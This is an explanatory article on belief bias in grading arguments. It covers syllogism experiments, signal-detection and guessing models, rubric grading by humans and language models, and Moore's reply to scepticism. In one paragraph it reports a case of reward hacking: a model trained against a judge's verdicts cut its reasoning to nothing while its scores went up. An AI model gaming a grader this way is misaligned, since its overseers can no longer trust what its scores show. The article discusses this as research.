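# Belief Bias in Grading Arguments by Their Conclusions

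## What belief bias is and why it matters for grading

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's reasoning by whether its conclusion seems true. Psychologists have reported it in logic puzzles since the 1920s. It matters whenever someone grades reasoning, whether that is a teacher marking essays, a reviewer assessing a journal submission, or a model grader (a language model asked to score or rank writing). Two short arguments show how this bias can give the worse argument the higher mark.

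> No rich people work hard. Some millionaires work hard. Therefore some millionaires are not rich.

> No highly trained dogs are vicious. Some police dogs are vicious. Therefore some highly trained dogs are not police dogs.

The conclusion about millionaires follows from its premises, although almost everyone rejects it. If no rich person works hard, the hard-working millionaires cannot be rich. The conclusion about dogs is true, since guide dogs are highly trained, but the premises don't prove it. Suppose the police owned every highly trained dog, along with some badly trained, vicious ones. Both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false. A grader who judges by the conclusions will pass the dog argument and fail the millionaire argument. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students test items with the same pattern in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic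 reasoning*. Of those students, 92% accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and only 46% accepted a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion.

### Validity, soundness, strength and believability

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, regardless of its topic. It is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true, so a sound argument has a true conclusion. The millionaire argument is valid but unsound because plenty of rich people work hard. Argument strength is how well the stated reasons support the conclusion. This is a looser standard that also applies to arguments that aren't deductive, and it is the one most essays call for. Believability is how plausible the conclusion seems to the judge before they read the argument. Research on language models often calls it plausibility.

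One of these properties can change while others stay the same. Suppose the argument about dogs kept its conclusion but had different premises: no police dogs work as guide dogs, and some highly trained dogs do. The conclusion would be as believable as before, but the argument would now be valid and sound. An argument can also give a strong reason to accept its conclusion without being valid. For example, a visitor to a dog show might count fifty highly trained dogs and see that none of them is with a police handler. Believability can also change while validity and soundness stay the same. In a country where inflation has cut the value of a million to the price of a loaf of bread, everyone would agree that some millionaires are not rich. The millionaire argument would still be valid there, and still unsound as long as some rich people there worked hard.

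The only fixed link is that a sound argument has a true conclusion, because its premises are true and its form is valid. As long as it is false that some millionaires are not rich, better premises can't make an argument for that claim sound. But a sound argument can have a conclusion that nearly everybody finds absurd.

Belief bias is letting the believability of a conclusion affect a judgment that should depend only on the reasoning. Whether a judgment should depend only on the reasoning is determined by the question being asked. A teacher asked whether any millionaires are poor should consult her beliefs about millionaires, but those beliefs are irrelevant when she is asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Soundness is a harder case because a person who is sure that a conclusion is false has some reason to suspect a premise, and philosophers dispute how strong that reason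 is.

### Other biases that can look the same

Confirmation bias concerns how people seek, interpret and remember evidence. A grader shows it by looking up the studies that contradict an essay and skipping the ones that support it. A grader shows belief bias by misjudging how the parts of the argument on the page connect, which can happen without looking anything up. The two biases can work together when a grader who dislikes a conclusion spends longer looking for objections and then takes marks off for the ones they find.

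Removing the author's name from an essay mostly prevents bias about the author's identity, but the grader still sees the conclusion. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected expert ratings of 951 critiques of positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other fields. Early in the project, they hid the source of each critique from the raters, calling the source an obvious confounder. They admit, however, that a rater can often tell when a language model wrote the text.

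Graders may also favour fluent or long writing. According to *AI as Essay Grader*, a research summary from the Technical University of Munich, the language model GPT-4 tended to reward polished language and neat formatting, while teachers paid more attention to the logic of the plot and the quality of the main part. But Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no sign that model graders favoured longer exam answers when they marked against a detailed scheme. Still, if essays for an unpopular view are clumsier than essays for the popular one, the prose alone could explain a gap in their marks.

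### What a grader does, and where the conclusion gets in

Some graders give a piece one overall mark. Others use a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as an explicit set of criteria for turning a complex judgment of quality into usable standards. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately. An atomic rubric breaks the judgment into yes-or-no items, such as whether the essay answers an objection to its own thesis. In a guide for students, the philosopher Jim Pryor says he grades how well the writer understands the issues, how good the arguments are, and how clear and organised the writing is.

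Cooper and colleagues use a more exact rubric for critiques of a stated position, with seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is the proportion of the position that would fail if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product measures how much of the position the critique refutes, so a critique with centrality 1 and strength 0.25 refutes a quarter of it. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. The rubric also scores clarity, "dead weight" (padding) and focus on a single issue. For the overall score, the rater starts with strength times centrality and adjusts it for insight, precision and errors.

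A rater's opinion of the conclusion can affect grading before any scoring starts, when the rater decides what the text means. Writers leave steps out and readers fill them in. Cooper and colleagues report that interpretation was perhaps their biggest source of stubborn disagreement, and that raters sometimes struggled over a vague critique that pointed towards a good objection without quite making it. A reader who already shares the writer's view can presumably supply more of the missing steps. The order of reading may matter as well. Lambell, Evans and Handley recount in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that, in the 1983 experiments, the influence of belief was mainly associated with referring to the conclusion first, and better logic with starting from the premises. Essay-writing guides such as Pryor's tell students to make the thesis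 obvious, so graders may know the conclusion before they read the premises.

Belief bias in the strict sense distorts a grader's judgment of whether the conclusion follows. Judging the premises is less clear-cut, because graders should use their own beliefs there. As Pomona College's *Advice for philosophy papers* puts it, a valid argument from "wildly false premises isn't very interesting". In their rubric, Cooper and colleagues accordingly tell raters to use their own degree of confidence in claims they cannot check, and to combine their own intuitions with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive. But a grader's intuitions about a premise are rarely independent of their opinion of the conclusion.

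In one case from Cooper and colleagues, four raters graded a critique of the view that only active interference by other people can reduce freedom, so poverty does not. The critique was that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by their government, it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. All four raters gave the critique a centrality of 1, but their strength scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 and their overall marks from 0.35 to 0.78. They still disagreed after discussion, because their scores depended on how compelling they found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues say that such reactions are often closely tied to a rater's view of the final question. They found that this caused much less disagreement than interpretation did, though they say the result might have been different with other raters.

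A grader's opinion of a conclusion can also affect how they use background knowledge. Another position in the collection is that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. A rater could credit the critique for the view's initial appeal or mark it down for the well-known objections to such views, and the raters did not always agree on how to balance the two. A grader who marks down for known objections only when the conclusion is unwelcome will grade unfairly, even if no single judgment looks wrong.

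Splitting the mark into separate criteria does not guarantee separate judgments. According to TUM's summary, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave an essay very similar scores on every criterion once they had formed a general impression, while the newer o1 distinguished more between criteria. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) guards against this by using a separate request to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 for each of six scores, so that one score cannot influence the next. Each request still contains the whole essay, including its conclusion, so a bias against the conclusion could lower all six scores.

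### Why philosophy is a hard case

In most exams, an answer key limits the harm from belief bias. Lin had models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions, producing 3,456 grades. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while the model grading it explained 0.2%. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained.

Philosophical questions usually have no official answer. Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Teachers grade on that basis. Tammo Lossau tells students that he presumes no correct answer when marking an argumentative essay. Pryor says that he and his fellow graders may disagree about the right conclusion, but "will have no trouble agreeing" on whether a student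 has argued well for one. He offers no data for this prediction that graders will agree.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that documents the disagreement among experts. Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept a view or merely lean toward it, and could endorse more than one answer. They split almost evenly on some questions. For example, 42.3% think time travel is metaphysically possible and 41.0% think it is impossible, according to the full figures in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Other views have little support, although philosophers have defended all of them in earnest.

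| View | What it holds | Accept or lean toward | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilism about composition | Things never make up a larger thing, so strictly there are no tables | 8.2% | 574 |
| External-world scepticism | Nobody knows that there is a world outside their own mind | 5.4% | 1,764 |
| Moral error theory | Nothing is right or wrong, and every claim that something is wrong is false | 5.3% | 1,024 |
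| Concrete possible worlds | Other ways things could have been are real worlds, as solid as this one | 4.6% | 1,063 |
| Eliminativism about consciousness | Consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, does not exist | 4.5% | 1,020 |

These are the opinions of philosophers who answered a survey, and a particular grader may find different things believable. For example, only 18.9% of the respondents accept or lean toward theism, which is far more popular outside philosophy departments.

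Scepticism is the clearest example of why such conclusions are hard to grade. One standard argument for it has two premises. The first is that if you know you have hands, you can know that you are not dreaming them. The second is that you cannot know that you are not dreaming them. It follows that you do not know you have hands. The argument is valid, and neither premise is absurd. Nearly all philosophers think it goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about the best reply. When the survey asked for the strongest response to scepticism, the most popular choice was a pragmatic one, with 22.8%. Another 22.1% chose the reply that a real external world best explains our experience, and 18.9% chose the reply that knowledge can depend on facts the knower is in no position to check. A grader marking an essay in defence of scepticism can therefore be confident that the argument fails, but has no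 agreed account of the error to mark against.

Pryor warns students against rejecting a philosopher's premise A just because the philosopher argues from it to a conclusion B that they find unattractive. Pryor grants that this reasoning may be correct but says it will still earn a mediocre grade, because it gives no reason against A beyond where A leads. A grader who marks down a premise because it leads to an unattractive conclusion has likewise given no other reason against it.

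### Model graders and what their scores are for

Language models now grade this kind of writing too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) has models score 747 of the critiques from Cooper and colleagues on all seven items and measures how far their scores differ from the human scores.

One position in the collection is that an "ought" can be derived from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry her. The objection in one critique is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, since that premise only reports what somebody believes. The objection in another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true, since that includes her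 moral beliefs. The same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques have the same popular conclusion, that the derivation fails. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9. Belief bias would produce a mark like that, but so would carelessness. Cooper and colleagues' diagnosis is closer to carelessness, since they say the model reached its verdict without much thought.

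A model grader's scores can also be used to train other models. *Autorubric* (2026) uses a grader's scores on each criterion as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *StoicLLM* (2026) applies rubric-based scoring to philosophical training, with a rubric that Claude Opus 4.6 drafted from an encyclopedia entry on Stoicism. That rubric deliberately rewards agreement with Stoic doctrine, so a high score does not mean the argument is good.

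Models trained this way can also learn behavior nobody wanted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model trained against another model's verdicts, with a bonus for short reasoning. The judge could not see the reasoning, and the average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the scores the judge gave went up. A grader that consistently took marks off unpopular conclusions could similarly teach a model to avoid them.

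## How syllogism experiments measure belief bias

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion, each about all, some or none of a class of things. The rules of logic determine which syllogisms are valid, so experimenters always know the right answer when they ask whether one is valid.

In their 1983 experiments, Evans and colleagues used four kinds of argument, combining valid or invalid logic with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. The millionaire argument is valid with an unbelievable conclusion, and the dog argument is invalid with a believable one. Using all four kinds lets researchers measure how much people respond to the logic and how much to the conclusion. The table shows one argument of each kind, adapted from an item about cigarettes, and the share of the 24 students who accepted arguments of that kind.

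| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
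| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The four arguments use only two pairs of premises and two conclusions. Swapping the conclusions makes a valid argument invalid while leaving its premises unchanged. To see why the third argument is invalid, suppose that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette and that some other cigarettes are cheap. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion is false because every addictive thing is a cigarette.

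Evans and colleagues told the students to assume the information they were given was true and to say "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed from it. Each student judged one argument of each kind, so the percentages stand for 22, 11, 22 and 2 students.

Later experimenters refined the design. The premise "No cigarettes are cheap" is itself doubtful, so a student might reject an argument because of it. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, avoided this by using a nonsense word in the premises, as in "No beers are krabbers". They also asked 34 other people to rate the conclusions from 1 (unbelievable) to 5 (believable). The believable conclusions averaged 4.95 and the unbelievable ones 1.59.

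### The effects of logic and belief

The effect of logic is the average acceptance rate for valid arguments minus the average for invalid ones. For the 1983 rates:

(92 + 46)/2 − (92 + 8)/2 = 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points

The effect of belief is the same sum with believable and unbelievable conclusions:

(92 + 92)/2 − (46 + 8)/2 = 92 − 27 = 65 percentage points

So believability made over three times as much difference as validity, although the students had been asked only about validity.

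The interaction is the effect of logic for believable conclusions minus the effect of logic for unbelievable ones:

(92 − 92) − (46 − 8) = −38 percentage points

The students accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones when they believed the conclusion, but accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when they did not. People therefore seem to reason better about conclusions they don't believe. Psychologists spent about three decades trying to explain this interaction between belief and validity, and most of their theories assume that it reflects a real difference in reasoning.

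### Explanations of the interaction

According to the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept the argument without checking the logic, and they work through the premises only if they find it unbelievable. Validity should then make no difference when the conclusion is believable, which is what happened in 1983, but later experiments usually find some difference. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) reports that in an experiment by the psychologists Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), people accepted 86% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 61% of invalid ones. People evidently do some checking even when they believe the conclusion.

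According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people first work out how the conclusion relates to the premises, and answer correctly if the premises either prove it or rule it out. If the conclusion is possible but not certain, the argument is invalid, but people who don't understand that the conclusion must follow necessarily fall back on whether they believe it. The account therefore predicts a belief effect only for invalid arguments whose conclusions are possible given the premises. This explains why 92% of students accepted the invalid, believable argument, but not why acceptance of valid arguments fell from 92% to 46% when the conclusion was unbelievable, since the premises of a valid argument prove its conclusion whether or not people believe it.

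Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, tested the two accounts against each other using only determinate syllogisms, in which the premises either prove the conclusion or rule it out. For example, "No cigarettes are cheap" and "Some addictive things are cheap" together rule out "All addictive things are cigarettes". With only these syllogisms, the interaction should remain if people skip the logic whenever they like the conclusion, and disappear if they fall back on belief only when a conclusion is possible but uncertain. The interaction disappeared in both experiments that made this comparison.

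That result is strong evidence against selective scrutiny, but it also fits a version of mental models theory. In this version, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion holds there. If it does, they stop if they believe the conclusion, but if they find it unbelievable, they look for another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

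A student given an invalid argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes might picture some costly whisky and a packet of cheap cigarettes that are not addictive. The conclusion holds in that picture and is true in real life, so the student accepts it without considering that every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. If the invalid argument instead concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive, the student's first picture may also fit the conclusion, but the conclusion sounds wrong. The student therefore keeps looking and finds that all the cigarettes could be both expensive and addictive. For determinate syllogisms, a second picture makes no difference, because the conclusion holds in every picture that fits the premises or in none.

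Newstead and colleagues ran three more experiments, the first designed to test the mental models theory against the misinterpreted necessity account. The results of all three supported mental models. The theory still needs an addition to explain why some students rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, since a valid argument has no counterexample for them to find.

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow thinking that uses working memory. In the best-known version, belief supplies a quick answer, which slower logical thinking sometimes overrides. People should therefore rely on belief more when hurried. They should also be able to judge whether a conclusion is believable without interference from its validity, because the belief-based answer comes first.

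The second prediction has not held up well. One experiment asked 45 students to judge validity on half the trials and believability on the other half. On the simplest arguments, which had the form "if p then q; p; therefore q", accuracy fell when logic and belief conflicted, by 30 percentage points for judgments of believability and 24 for judgments of validity. In a follow-up experiment with complex syllogisms, belief interfered with judgments of validity more than logic interfered with judgments of believability. People seem to process logic and belief at the same time, with whichever is easier interfering with the other.

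A related account, selective processing, combines the fast response to the conclusion with the search for counterexamples. In this account, people look for a case that confirms a believable conclusion or refutes an unbelievable one. Like the other accounts, it implies that people are better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they doubt the conclusion. An older proposal, transitive-chain theory, predicts that they are worse, because unbelievable material adds to their mental load.

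### Separating sensitivity from leniency

All these theories assume that the interaction shows a difference in how well people reason. But acceptance rates also depend on how willing people are to say "valid". A student who calls every argument valid will accept all the valid ones without showing any skill. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to give one of the answers.

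Suppose each argument strikes the judge as having some degree of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid ones look convincing and some valid ones look odd. On a scale of felt strength, the valid arguments would form one bell curve and the invalid ones another, further to the left but overlapping the first. The judge sets a threshold on this scale and says "valid" to everything above it.

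Two rates describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of valid arguments the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of invalid arguments the judge accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations, and its usual symbol is d′ ("d prime"). The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Assuming both curves have the same width, the formulas are:

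d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell valid from invalid arguments. A negative c means the judge is lenient, and a positive c means strict.

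In the 1983 experiment, H and F were both 0.92 for believable conclusions. Since z(0.92) is about 1.41, d′ is 1.41 − 1.41 = 0 and c is −1.41. For unbelievable conclusions, H was 0.46 and F was 0.08, with z values of about −0.10 and −1.41, so d′ is about 1.3 and c is about 0.75. On these figures, the students were far stricter about unbelievable conclusions and also much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, so the interaction remains when the results are expressed as d′ and c.

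But estimates from so few people are fragile, especially when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If one more student had accepted the valid argument with the believable conclusion and one fewer had accepted the invalid one, the rates would have been 23 and 21 out of 24, and d′ would have been 0.58 instead of 0.

The experiment by Dube, Rotello and Heit gives a different picture:

| Conclusion | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | H − F | d′ | c |
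|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones gives 0.36 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.25 for believable ones. This is the usual interaction, in which people appear to reason better about unbelievable conclusions. Measured by d′, the gap is proportionally much smaller, while the threshold for accepting an argument differs greatly between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

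### ROC curves and the case for response bias

Whether to trust the subtraction or d′ depends on how the two rates change when only the threshold moves. To measure this, Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people to say "valid" or "invalid" and then rate their confidence on a three-point scale, giving six possible responses from "surely valid" to "surely invalid".

Those responses let a researcher see how the same person would have done with stricter or looser thresholds. The researcher first counts only the surest "valid" answers as acceptances, which gives a low hit rate and a low false alarm rate. Adding the next most confident answers raises both rates, and so on down the scale. Plotting the five pairs of rates, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Points on the same curve have the same sensitivity and differ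 only in leniency. A person with better sensitivity has a curve closer to the top left corner, where hits are high and false alarms are low.

If subtracting false alarms from hits were a good measure of reasoning, an ROC would be a straight line, since relaxing the threshold would raise both by equal amounts. Signal detection theory instead predicts a curve, because once a judge accepts most valid arguments, further leniency mostly lets in invalid ones. Dube, Rotello and Heit found curves. People also tend to be more lenient about believable conclusions, where their hit rate then has little room to rise. The subtraction therefore makes their reasoning about those conclusions look worse even if it has not changed.

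When they fitted their signal detection model, the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay at different points on the same curve. They concluded that believability changes only people's readiness to say "valid". If they were right, much of the theorising since 1983 had tried to explain an effect on reasoning that did not exist.

One of their experiments used abstract problems, with no believable or unbelievable content. They told one group that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another that 15% were, when the true figure was 50% for both. This made the first group more lenient than the second. Rotello and Heit later analysed the results as if the lenient group had been judging believable conclusions and the strict group unbelievable ones. Accuracy was 74% where "belief" agreed with logic and 44% where it conflicted with logic. Neuroscientists had taken such gaps as a sign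 that the brain had difficulty overriding belief. Rotello and Heit point out that a gap must appear whenever people accept more arguments of one kind than of the other, regardless of any change in their reasoning. A higher error rate on arguments where logic and belief conflict is therefore good evidence of belief bias, but it can't show that people have become worse at telling valid from invalid.

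### Klauer and Kellen's reply

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 with a different model of what happens when someone judges a syllogism. It came from work that Klauer had published with Musch and Naumer in 2000, and Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018) set it out in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*. With some probability r, the person works out whether the argument is valid and gives the correct answer. Otherwise they guess, saying "valid" with probability g. There are no degrees of felt strength. If r is the same for valid and invalid arguments, then:

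H = r + (1 − r)g

F = (1 − r)g

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves H − F = r, so if this model is right, the difference between the acceptance rates correctly measures reasoning. The model's ROC is a straight line. Applied to the 1983 rates, the model implies that the students worked out none of the arguments with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones. It also implies that when they guessed, they said "valid" 92% of the time for believable conclusions and about 13% of the time for unbelievable ones. Under this model, too, the students had a large response bias, in addition to the difference in reasoning.

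Klauer and Kellen argued that the ROC is straight when people only answer "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most of these experiments. They reported that the guessing model fitted older data significantly better than the signal detection model, and fitted Dube, Rotello and Heit's data somewhat better. They also found that data to be consistent with misinterpreted necessity. They concluded that belief bias is more than a response bias.

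They also objected that, even if the curves do bend, two sets of results on the same curve need not mean that people move their threshold. Believable conclusions might instead make every argument feel stronger, valid or not, while the threshold stays still. Both bell curves would then shift right by the same distance, and the acceptance rates would be exactly the same as if the threshold had moved.

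Stephens and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in their 2017 experiments. In one, 38 students judged a mixture of believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the other, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believability only makes arguments feel stronger, each group should set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups should have similar acceptance rates. But the belief effect was as clear between these two groups as within the mixed one. In 2019 they published a fuller version with their conclusion as its title, *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes).

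Their inference depends on people adjusting to the set of arguments they are given. If students instead arrive with a fixed idea of how convincing an argument has to feel before they call it "valid", a boost in felt strength would produce the same result, and the experiment would not distinguish the two explanations.

### When belief does affect reasoning

Some people seem to reason differently about conclusions they doubt. *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) compared ROC curves for simple syllogisms, which take one mental picture to solve, with those for complex ones, which take several. Believability affected accuracy on the complex syllogisms but not on the simple ones. In the second experiment, it had no effect on accuracy when people had to answer quickly or when they had low cognitive capacity.

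The effect at issue is the extra accuracy that comes from examining an unbelievable conclusion more closely. Hurried people and weaker reasoners gain nothing from being suspicious, because they lack the time or the ability to search for counterexamples. They can still be biased, though, by being more lenient towards conclusions they believe.

The same psychologists also tried a procedure that removes the threshold from the judgment. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Verde and Handley), people saw two syllogisms and had to choose the valid one, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not favor either. Belief bias did not appear when both syllogisms were fully visible. It returned in later experiments that let people view only one set of premises at a time, and people were again more accurate about the unbelievable conclusions, so the layout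 apparently changed how they approached the task.

A meta-analysis published in 2018 combined the raw data from 22 studies with 993 participants, all of whom had rated their confidence on a six-point scale. It allowed for differences between people, between studies and between forms of syllogism. Most earlier analyses had lumped these together, which can mislead. For example, two judges might both have a d′ of 1, but the lenient one accepts 84% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, while the strict one accepts 31% and 7%. Their pooled rates are about 57% and 28%, which gives a d′ of only 0.76.

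With those differences taken into account, average sensitivity was almost identical for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The data favoured "practically no difference" over the alternative by a factor of about seven. The meta-analysis also found that the two bell curves have roughly equal widths, so the simple formula for d′ is good enough for most older experiments without confidence ratings. The formula seems to become unreliable when performance is extreme, which is another reason not to rely on the 1983 d′ of 0 for believable conclusions.

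An average difference of zero can hide differences between groups that cancel out. The meta-analysis reanalyzed one large study in which 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. The 111 people who got at least one problem right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who got none right scored 0.49 and 0.55, which are too close to tell which is higher. This fits the 2013 findings on cognitive ability, but it comes from splitting one sample, and getting a single trick question right is a rough way to identify an analytic thinker.

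Winiger and colleagues used the guessing model to address this question. They gave 354 people eight syllogisms each and let them answer "I don't know" as well as "yes" or "no", which made it possible to estimate reasoning and guessing separately. The data were between 16 and 232 times as likely if believability affected guesses as if it did not, depending on how large an effect the researchers had assumed beforehand. For reasoning, the same comparison never favoured either side by more than a factor of two. However, the model counts faulty reasoning as guessing, so if people talked themselves into a bad argument, that would show up as response bias.

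### What researchers now agree on

Belief has a large effect on which arguments people accept, and much of that effect is a difference in leniency. This holds in both the bell-curve model and the guessing model, even though they predict different ROC shapes. Researchers who favor either model accept that raw acceptance rates cannot settle whether reasoning has changed. The 1983 interaction might come from better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions or from a stricter threshold on a curved ROC, and we can't tell which from the four percentages.

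Researchers still disagree about how often reasoning changes as well. The evidence for a change is strongest when capable people have enough time to work on a difficult problem, and in those cases the change favours the conclusions they doubt. Researchers also don't know whether believability moves the threshold or makes arguments feel stronger. Some psychologists question how the problem has been set up. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue that theories which treat reasoning as a matter of probability don't need to set logic against belief.

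### What this means for grading

A teacher who is merely stricter about unwelcome conclusions can still tell which essays are better. Suppose she takes eight marks off every essay that defends a view she rejects. Those essays stay in the right order, and adding eight marks to each would correct their grades. The same correction works whether her threshold has moved or the essays feel weaker to her.

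If the rates from Dube, Rotello and Heit carried over to pass-fail grading, the teacher would pass 86% of good essays and 61% of bad ones when she liked the conclusion, and 68% and 32% when she did not. If she lowered the pass mark for essays with unwelcome conclusions until 61% of the bad ones passed, about 89% of the good ones would pass. This would remove the penalty for unwelcome conclusions, and she would distinguish good essays from bad as well as she did when she liked the conclusion.

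Lost sensitivity is a different problem because changing the pass mark can't fix it. Suppose she passed 92% of the good essays and 92% of the bad ones, like the students judging believable conclusions in 1983. If she raised the pass mark until only half the good essays passed, half the bad ones would still pass too. Her marks wouldn't show which essays were better, so somebody would have to read the essays again.

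Even a simple shift can be corrected only if its size is known, and a gap in average marks could partly reflect weaker essays. Measuring the penalty requires essays of known or matched quality, marked on a scale, because a "fail" doesn't show how close the essay came to passing. Each grader needs a separate correction, because pooling marks from a strict grader and a lenient one can make them look worse at telling good essays from weak ones.

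Training graders might achieve no more than a correction would. Crane (2015), in *Debiasing Reasoning*, reports that Heit and Rotello applied signal detection theory to attempts at reducing belief bias and found that the attempts had changed only response bias. That would be enough for a grader whose only fault was strictness, but would not help one who could no longer tell good arguments from bad.

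Careful graders may have that second fault with essays they agree with, where they least expect it. If they resemble the more analytic people in the 2018 reanalysis, they will mark essays they disagree with too harshly but rank them in roughly the right order. They will be more generous to essays they agree with, and worse at telling which of those deserve good marks.

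## When an implausible conclusion is a fair reason to doubt an argument

A grader who thinks less of an argument because of its conclusion may be reasoning well. Someone who is sure that all millionaires are rich, and who knows a millionaire who works hard, ought to doubt the premise that no rich people work hard. In the syllogism experiments, such doubt did not justify answering "invalid", because the psychologists told people to assume the premises. Essay graders get no such instruction, and in philosophy people usually disagree about the premises.

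### Moore's reply to the sceptic

G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher, gave the best-known defence of arguing from a false conclusion to a false premise. The sceptic argues that you do not know you have hands, because you cannot know that you are not dreaming them. A follower of Moore argues in reverse that you do know you have hands, so you can know that you are not dreaming them. Both arguments are valid, so a reader has to choose between them by deciding whether it is more certain that they know they have hands or that they cannot know they are not dreaming.

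In "Four Forms of Scepticism", Moore considered Bertrand Russell's view that Moore did not know for certain that he was holding a pencil. Moore thought this view rested on four assumptions, and he felt less certain of any one of them than he did of knowing that it was a pencil. He agreed with three of the assumptions, so he rejected the fourth, that arguments from analogy or induction never yield certain knowledge.

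Sceptics found Moore's reply too easy. Lycan, a philosopher sympathetic to Moore, describes the revival of scepticism in the 1970s and quotes Keith Lehrer's complaint that the sceptic "has been ruled out by fiat". Lehrer has a point, since Moore relies on the confidence that the sceptic is questioning. But the sceptic also relies on confidence, in the premises of the sceptical argument, and has no more right than Moore to assume that it outweighs the other side's.

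*So was Moore basically right* (2025) raises a different difficulty by arguing that the best sceptical paradoxes arise from what people already accept before they do any philosophy. If so, a Moorean can't dismiss the sceptic's premises as a philosopher's invention, because they come from common sense, just as the belief that we have hands does. The essay still does not side with the sceptic. Following Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, it holds that all enquiry rests on presuppositions that enquiry did not establish, and that the sceptic mistakes this fact about knowledge for a reason to think we have none.

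### How much doubt the premises must carry

Probability theory makes Moore's comparison exact. Define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. Adams and Levine state a theorem about any valid argument: the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Writing u for uncertainty, C for the conclusion and P₁ to Pₙ for the premises:

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

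In a valid argument, whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false. The sum is larger if two premises could be false together, because it counts those cases twice.

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) gives the example of a test in which you think it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Your uncertainties add up to 30%, so you must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if the three are playing tennis and you give the same odds for Mary beating John and John beating Sue, you may still think that Mary has no chance against Sue, because those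 two wins wouldn't guarantee that Mary beats Sue. The 70% minimum applies only when the premises guarantee the conclusion.

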